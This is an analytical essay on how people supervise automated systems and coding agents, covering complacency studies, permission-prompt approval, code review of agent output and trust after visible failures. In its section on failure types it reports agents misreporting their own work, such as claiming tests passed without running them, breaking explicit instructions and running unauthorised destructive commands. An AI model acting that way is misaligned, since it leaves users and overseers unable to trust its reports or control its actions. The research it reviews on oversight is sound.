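People also miss errors for other reasons. Tired people miss them however reliable the system is, and do better after a rest. Grier (2003) argues that keeping watch is itself tiring, contrary to the older view that it is tedious but undemanding. In typical laboratory tasks, people have to catch only 2% to 5% of events, and the share may be lower at work. A user who thinks poorly of the agent may still press "approve" out of habit after approving the last forty prompts. A developer may also decide that a diff isn't worth ten minutes of reading and stop reading,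 which is the right choice if the error rate is too low to justify checking.

These causes are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The paper also describes attention as central to both complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem the aid failed to point out.

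### Failures in a flight simulator

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

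After about 20 minutes, people working with a routine of constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people working with one whose reliability varied. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap, because both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. They were evidently able to monitor the systems, but did so less well when other tasks competed for their attention.

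The experiment is weaker evidence that people check a better system less. It compared constant with varying reliability, and the constant condition included both low and high reliability. People may have checked less because the system's reliability was predictable, in which case a consistently mediocre agent could have the same effect as a consistently good one.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives the person no reason to look. The same may be true of an agent's report. A developer will probably investigate if the agent wrongly reports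 that a test failed, but may move on if it wrongly reports that every test passed.

### Automation that does more of the work

An alarm only reports a problem, while an agent chooses what to do about it and does it. Researchers call this difference the degree of automation, which rises as a system goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

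They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one twice, by degree of automation and by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

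When the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it (average correlation 0.51). When it broke down and they had to take over, more automation tended to go with worse performance (−0.34), though that average comes from only nine experiments, five of which found the harmful effect. Both correlations were stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in a subset of six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose an action. Coding agents do much more than analyse information, but this subset is small, and the researchers picked it out after the main analysis.

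Ranking also discards the size of each effect, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the method can support conclusions about how automation affects performance. In their own test with professional operators in a simulated nuclear control room, they found no such trade-off.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and the automation was there to help operators deal with such faults. The study had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved. Still, the 2014 meta-analysis included few experiments with real operators in complex settings, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work.

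A high degree of automation is also different from high reliability. A new model may make fewer errors on each job and also let a user delegate more, but the meta-analysis covers only the delegation.

Even if people check a better system less, fewer errors may get through overall. If 10% of a model's code changes are faulty and a developer catches 60% of those, four faulty changes in every 100 reach customers. If a new model lowers the error rate to 3% but the developer starts skimming and catches only 10% of the faulty changes, 2.7 get through. But if the new model's error rate is 5% and the developer stops reviewing altogether, five get through, which is more than with the old model.

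### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The closest test of whether a better AI system reduces checking comes from recruitment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Recruiters opened the sections of a CV by clicking buttons, and the software recorded each click and the time they took.

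Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with a system how accurate it was. Recruiters judged four applicants alone and then eight with the AI, learning after each decision whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applicants, whom they judged without feedback. Recruiters received an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

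| Average per applicant | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Clicks | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Agreed with the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decided correctly | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

The figures for time, clicks and correct decisions with AI add the estimated effect of each system to the average without AI.

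Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each applicant than those with the 75% AI, a statistically significant difference. Dell'Acqua describes them as falling asleep at the wheel, but they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI and opened as many sections. Recruiters with the 75% AI were the unusual group, taking 50% longer than everyone else. They opened hardly any more sections, so they probably spent the extra time weighing what they had read against advice they knew to be doubtful. The comparison still suggests that people would check the work less after moving from a weaker agent to a stronger one, though not necessarily less than if they had no agent.

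The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two groups, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline statistically significant difference.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the AI would have done far better without the recruiters, who overrode it often enough to lower its accuracy from 85% to 74%. By that standard, they were checking it too much, or at least badly.

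We can roughly estimate how often recruiters rejected right and wrong recommendations from the averages for agreement and accuracy. By this estimate, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones, while those with the 75% AI rejected more than 90% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones. The estimate deserves little weight, because 90% is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, but it fits the idea that recruiters examined the weaker AI's advice more closely.

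It is also unclear what the recruiters were responding to. The instructions for the better AI gave a higher accuracy figure, but they also described the AI as performing "very well" instead of "well" and making "a few" mistakes instead of "some". Collins suspects that any effect came from the wording and not the number. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

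Recruiters could have learned little about the AI from their eight practice decisions with it, because the better system would have got 6.8 right on average and the weaker one 6. Their beliefs about the AI must have come largely from the description, so the experiment is more relevant to perceived capability than a test of reliability alone. But the two systems also gave different recommendations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from that of the advice.

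Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which workers behave rationally. A worker can accept the AI's advice or make an effort and be sure of the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose the worker gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.2 by making the effort, which puts the threshold at 20%. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the worker makes the effort and gets every decision right, for a net gain of 0.8 per decision. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the worker accepts its advice and gets 85% of decisions right, for an average gain of 0.85. The better AI benefits the worker but leaves the employer with more wrong decisions. Huang and colleagues describe a similar conflict between workers and employers.

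In this model too, workers choose how much effort to make based on how accurate they think the AI is. Those who underrate it make more effort, which never makes their decisions worse. That conclusion assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which was plainly false for the recruiters. Even when they knew the AI was right more than 99% of the time, they overrode it for 15% of applicants, and almost all of those overrides were wrong.

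### Approving a dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Claude Code's maker, Anthropic, reports a direct test of whether people supervising a coding agent check its actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

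Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Complacency would produce this decline, because testers who have read dozens of harmless prompts learn that reading them rarely reveals a problem. But fatigue and habit would produce it too, since testers who had seen more prompts had also worked longer and pressed the same button more often. A rest after the fortieth prompt would help separate fatigue from complacency, because it should restore a tired tester's attention but not change what a complacent one has learned. The testers who passed 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start, since people who skim get through more prompts in a given time. Anthropic does not report how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

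Complacency that built up during the session also can't explain most of the failures. About five in six testers approved the command even early on, when they had seen few harmless prompts. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, where users approve nearly all of them. Others may not have recognised the command as dangerous.

Or the testers may not have cared. They worked in an environment that Anthropic had set up for the study, not on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed, and their *L* in the checking rule was close to zero. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Either influence could have been stronger, so the 13.6% may be too low or too high for developers working on their own projects.

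Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user has chosen another default. The company reports that the automated check behind this mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study as part of the announcement, and it benefits when its agent can work longer without interruption.

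The study is good evidence that people seldom catch dangerous actions at permission prompts. But it did not vary what testers believed about the model, so it can't show whether they would catch even fewer if they thought the agent was more capable.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. They also argued that a missed failure does not prove that someone watched too little. A person monitoring several instruments has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. Showing that an operator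 was complacent therefore means working out how often an ideal observer would have looked, and then showing that the operator looked less often.

Whether it is reasonable to skip reading permission prompts depends on how often they contain dangerous commands. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes five seconds and catches 90% of dangerous commands, and that catching one saves ten hours of repairs. Reading prompts then saves time overall if more than about one in 6,500 is dangerous. A developer who reads none of them is careless if the true rate is one in 1,000, but sensible if it is one in 20,000. Few users could say which rate is closer to their own agent's.

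In the simulator experiment, participants caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This result alone isn't enough to answer the objection, because even an ideal observer would look at the gauges less often with three tasks than with monitoring alone.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and identifies the one with the lowest penalty. In this model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Under the checking rule, by contrast, each check becomes less valuable as the error rate falls.

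The model gave each side of the dispute some support when applied to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, so their performance was not optimal. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make it less efficient. They improved possibly because they were still learning how to divide their attention among the tasks.

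Another response is to stop using the word "complacency" and look at how people judge risk. Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who recommends asking whether a person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In 2015, a team of British railway workers near Doncaster had a near miss with a train. They had walked back from their work site safely earlier that day while trains were running, and assumed they could do so again after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had been a factor. Innes-Jones's question gives a more useful diagnosis: they judged the danger by a single walk that had happened to go safely.

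Two developers might stop reading an agent's changes for different reasons. One believes that 1% of the changes contain serious errors, when the true figure is 8%. The other knows that it is 8% but stops reading because customers will bear most of the losses. Better information about the agent might get the first developer to start reading again, but it would not change what the second does, because the second already knows the error rate.

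## How much users of coding agents check

A coding agent's software can log which prompts a user approves, which plans they reject and when they interrupt the agent. These logs come from people working on their own projects, whereas participants in Anthropic's tester experiment had nothing at stake. The logs do not record what users thought of the model.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

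Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The shop's developer might once have approved every edit to the discount code, but now lets the agent run and stops it if it starts rewriting the tax rules.

But the interruption rate is a rough measure of checking. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time to interrupt in each turn. If their turns were twice as long, 9% per turn would be 4.5% for the same amount of work, slightly less than the beginners' 5%. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was that the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent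 was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in auto-approve may also exaggerate how much individuals change. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have auto-approved more from the start. For example, if one new user in ten used auto-approve in 42% of sessions and the rest used it in 18%, new users would average about 20%. If only the first group ever reached 750 sessions, the average there would be 42%, even though nobody had changed their habits.

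Product defaults could produce the same curve. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users who wanted auto-approve from the start still had to find the setting and turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. Users' later sessions also often ran on newer models, so the curve cannot separate the effect of growing experience from that of better software.

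### Longer turns and new models

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

This rise was smooth, even though new models came out along the way. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended only on capability, the longest turns would have jumped in length with each release. It suggests that heavy users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work while the product improved. It also concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

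The argument refutes the claim it addresses. The published curve is a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over a week but not over three months. Slow adoption is also an unlikely explanation, because the people who run the longest turns are probably among the first to try a new model.

But perceived capability may rise gradually even when actual capability jumps. A developer might try a new model on a 20-minute job, see it succeed, and give it slightly longer jobs each week until January. The curve would then rise smoothly even if the new release had caused the whole change. The smooth curve is evidence that users don't respond immediately to new models, but they may still respond as they discover what a model can do.

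Harder tasks could also explain longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over that period, while data analysis, writing and running software became more common. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers would charge, rose by 27%. These estimates are coarse and describe average sessions, not the longest one in 1,000, but they show that the work was changing. Perceived capability may have caused some of that change, because people may give bigger jobs to a model they think is more capable. An analysis that compared only jobs of equal size would miss that effect.

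The user base was changing too. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If such changes can shorten the longest turns, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn. Default approval settings are a weaker explanation here, because Claude Code asked for approval by default throughout the period.

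Records from Anthropic's staff fit the capability explanation better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent needed less correction, it was reasonable to intervene less. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and staff who build a model are better placed than most users to learn what it can do.

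### From single actions to plans and results

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Users can easily correct a misunderstanding like the one about the discount policy when they review a plan, but they might never notice it while answering forty separate requests to open files and run tests.

The two percentages do not measure how well people check, though. Someone who rejects a plan may have found an error, changed their mind or wanted another option. Approving nearly every prompt may be right if nearly every action is harmless. Prompts also greatly outnumber plans. In a job with one plan and 40 prompts, users would on average reject 0.39 plans and refuse 1.2 actions at these rates, so they could be blocking more actions than plans.

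The 97% also leaves out actions that didn't trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. About 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

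Approving actions one by one may not have protected users much. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged as suspicious. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are not the rates in ordinary use, because every session had been flagged. People who chose auto mode may also have had safer work or better-protected computers, which could explain some of the difference.

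Users and agents divide decisions in a similar way. For the June study, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer who has chosen the discount policy can focus on whether the new totals follow it and let the agent choose the files and commands. The study did not record whether users read the finished code, so these figures do not show how often users who made a decision also checked the result.

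More expert users also got more work from each instruction. One prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows how the books should balance can be an expert without being able to program.

Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the work and the users. After accounting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found only 9% more actions for each step up its five-level scale of expertise. Over four steps, that comes to about 41%, compared with 140% in the unadjusted figures. The model that rated expertise based its ratings partly on what users asked Claude to verify, so expert sessions contain more requests for verification partly by definition and are not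 independent evidence that experts check more.

In customers' own agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Under the checking rule, complex tasks would warrant more checking if they risked larger losses, but approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Some customers may also have reviewed the finished work without this appearing in the records.

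### Whether the checks find errors

Usage logs seldom record whether the work was correct, so they cannot show how many errors users missed. Besides the interviews about everyday AI use discussed earlier, *Looks Fine to Me* includes an experiment with planted errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it contained an error that the tests missed. The code had to pass the tests before participants could submit it, but participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

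One task involved adding up a customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which there are results. They nearly always checked something, but their checks were often unrelated to the error.

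| How far the checking got | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without targeted checking. They succeeded in 65% of the tasks where they examined a specific risk, and in 6% of the rest. People who knew what to examine may also have been better programmers, so telling everyone to write targeted tests might not raise their success rate to 65%.

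These results affect when a check is worthwhile. The earlier discount example assumed that ten minutes of checking would catch 60% of serious errors, so the check was worthwhile if the error rate was above 5.6%. If the check caught only 39% of serious errors, that threshold would rise to 8.5%. If it caught only 6%, the threshold would be over 50%, and the developer would do better to skip that check and find a more useful one.

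Participants rarely realised that their checks had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught the error than their confidence was, averaging 4.14 for errors they caught and 3.49 for errors they missed.

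Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents had no detectable relationship with success. If the same holds for Claude Code, a user with 750 sessions may have become better at directing the agent without becoming better at finding its mistakes.

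The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt too unimportant for much effort. The share of errors fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the charges task. The 39% is therefore specific to these planted errors, and professional developers could do much better or worse on code they know.

Professionals can also overlook a risk they have just been discussing. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Each developer chose whether to add a feature, start a project or fix a fault. Every task had security implications, but the instructions did not mention security.

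According to the main account of the results, none of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt, though in one passage the number who left it out is 12. Only two found security problems that the instructions had not pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code took a user's identity from the submitted request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a risk the developer had not considered.

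Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. Their observations support the idea that people leave security out of their requests, but the study had no comparison group coding without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the change. The sample is also small, and one developer who was satisfied with the agent's code said it would not be good enough at work. Neither years of experience nor training with AI tools reliably predicted who found the problems.

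In a mid-2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues collected researchers' written accounts of how they checked code for one recent task in their own work. Most respondents were at US universities. Of the 506 accounts detailed enough to classify, 53% mentioned running the code, 23% inspecting its output and 19% reading it. Only about 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by another person.

Running the code reveals errors more reliably in some tasks than in others. A researcher can see whether a chart has the right colours, but a program that merges two datasets may run without errors and still drop half the records. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, running the code was the only check mentioned. Running the discount repair would show that the checkout no longer crashes, but not that it charges the right amount.

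These researchers mostly used chatbots. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of them, and Claude Code for only seven people. They may also have made checks they did not mention. Their accounts are weak evidence about how often agent users test their code, but they show how much people relied on visible results before agents were common in research.

### What developers say

Developers often describe their trust in AI as conditional on checking its output. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents at work, and 14,304 answered.

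| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. It calculates the 87% by adding up the four answers that begin with "trust". The rise is doubtful because the two surveys appear to have offered different answer choices. Someone who trusts output only after verifying it might have chosen "somewhat distrust" on an ordinary trust scale.

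The answers fit the plan and prompt figures fairly well. Few developers say they trust AI with important decisions, and most say their trust depends on the risk or on how easily they can check. But people may overestimate how easy checking is. The participants who missed the refund error could have tested for it in a minute, but they handed in the code believing it was right.

Developers also report keeping AI away from some risky work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers who restrict an agent to familiar code could reasonably spend less time on each check, because errors would do less harm and be easier to recognise.

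Verification still takes considerable effort. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, based on more than 1,100 responses, describes verification as a new bottleneck and reports that faster code generation has not brought the large productivity gains many people expected. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

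### Beliefs about the model

A few studies connect people's opinions of an AI with how carefully they work. In an early experiment, Perry and colleagues (2023) compared people who wrote security-related code with and without an AI assistant. According to Bappy and colleagues, those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Perry and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code.

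Distrust may have led those participants to check more. But people who understand security are more likely to notice a bad suggestion and to write safe code themselves, so skill could explain the result even if trust had no effect on checking. The assistant was also much weaker than current agents, and distrusting it was often justified.

O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in a generative AI tool reported less critical evaluation of its output. This finding is closer to perceived capability, but it relies on self-reports, and people may have been confident in the tool because the task was easy. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said they stopped paying attention after checking a system's work for a while and deciding that it was good.

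None of these studies experimentally varied what users believed about a model's capability. Users' jobs, skills and experiences shaped those beliefs, and any of these could also affect how much they checked. Approval settings are not a reliable sign of those beliefs either. Anthropic reports that engineers at the software company Gusto were moving towards turning off permission checks because they were tired of the prompts.

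A company with such logs could compare the same users on similar tasks just before and after a new model's release, with the approval settings unchanged. That would remove some of the differences in skill and experience, but it would not separate users' response to the new model's name from their response to better work.

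## What a visible failure does to trust

A failure can lower trust if the user notices and remembers it, but an error that stays hidden may not lower trust at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. The researchers told the model which of two answers to argue for, so that on the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the last question, it always argued against the student's own answer. When students never learned the correct answers, 90% switched to the model's answer on the last question if it had been right on the first four, and 89% did if it had been wrong on all four.

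The students rated the model that was always wrong as making incorrect statements more often than the one that was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this suspicion did not change how they acted.

### Failures of ability, scope and honesty

An agent can fail because it can't do the job, does more than the user asked, or misreports its work. In the online shop, it might miscalculate the discount, rewrite the tax rules while fixing the discount, or report that the tests passed when it never ran them. A false report counts here as a failure of honesty even if the agent has nothing like an intention to deceive.

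*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then discarded those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Nearly all the episodes are visible failures, because an episode counts only if the developer reacted.

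| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes have several labels. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and badly formed commands are failures of ability, but developers complained more often about agents violating their instructions. Some violations were serious, such as running destructive commands that nobody had authorised, while others only concerned working style, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to.

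The ranking partly reflects what people bother to complain about. A developer can fix a small bug in the editor, but has to write to the agent to stop it from ignoring an instruction. Tang and colleagues also found that failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

Users can see that something went wrong without knowing what kind of failure it was. In one version of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the correct answers. Those who had the always-wrong model thought it about as likely that the model had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). It had in fact been instructed to mislead them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these students could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of integrity.

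### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people lose faith in machines after seeing them make errors. In its first experiment, 361 people used real data about past business school students, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how successful each student had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

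The researchers varied what participants saw before choosing between the model's predictions and their own. Some made 15 predictions and learned the right answers, some saw 15 of the model's predictions with the right answers, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and participants earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

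The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions at all. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

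The same pattern appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, and in a task about US air travel where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. The published test statistics give a rough upper limit on the effect's size. The table shows how much less often people chose the model if they had seen both it and a human make predictions than if they had not seen the model's predictions.

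| Experiment | Participants | Everyone who saw both | Only those who saw the model do better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business students, own predictions | 361 | 41 points | 33 points |
| Air travel, own predictions | 410 | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| Air travel, larger repeat | 1,036 | 16 points | 12 points |
| Business students, another person's predictions | 354 | 24 points | 17 points |

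The effect is therefore real, but its size varies a lot and was smallest where the model had the biggest advantage. The tasks and participants also differed, so the model's advantage may not be the reason. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger repeat because earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. In that repeat, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% chose it if they had not seen it predict, and a smaller majority, 55%, still chose it after seeing its errors.

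Participants in the experiments also had to hand over either all their predictions or none, whereas the shop's developer can keep using an agent after a bad fix and read its next changes more closely. The experiments measured reliance, so they don't show whether a visible failure makes people check more.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite tendency, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start out favouring the algorithm and change their minds when they see it err. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no predictions were indeed more confident in the model than in themselves.

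Recent evidence on language models fits this explanation. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time. Some advisers had been right on every earlier question and others on half of them, which students could see because they always learned the correct answers. Compared with a perfect record, a record with errors lowered students' trust in the language model more than their trust in the human advisers, even though they trusted the model more overall.

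### The expectation of perfection

One explanation for this harsher treatment is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so any error surprises them. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* summarises research in which people with high expectations lost more trust after a machine's error than after a person's. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) is an influential paper on the subject. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), the study found that people who saw an automated system make errors came to distrust it unless the researchers explained why the errors might occur.

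People's expectations of a model can be unrealistic. In the larger air travel experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the task was to rank the 50 states by number of departing passengers. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 30 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had watched the model make predictions expected 15, which was still too high.

But high expectations of a machine may not make trust in it fragile. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separates high expectations from the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted a loss of trust after errors. On this evidence, a developer who thinks a flagship model is excellent but expects it to get some discount fixes wrong would not be especially likely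 to lose trust when it does.

### Whether failures count for more than successes

The model's record began to matter when Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer to the last question. For questions students were unsure about, the results with and without feedback come from separate studies. For questions students had answered correctly and confidently, they come from a single experiment in which the researchers assigned feedback at random.

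| Last question | Model's earlier record | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student unsure | Always right | 90% | 95% |
| Student unsure | Always wrong | 89% | 61% |
| Student sure and correct | Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Student sure and correct | Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

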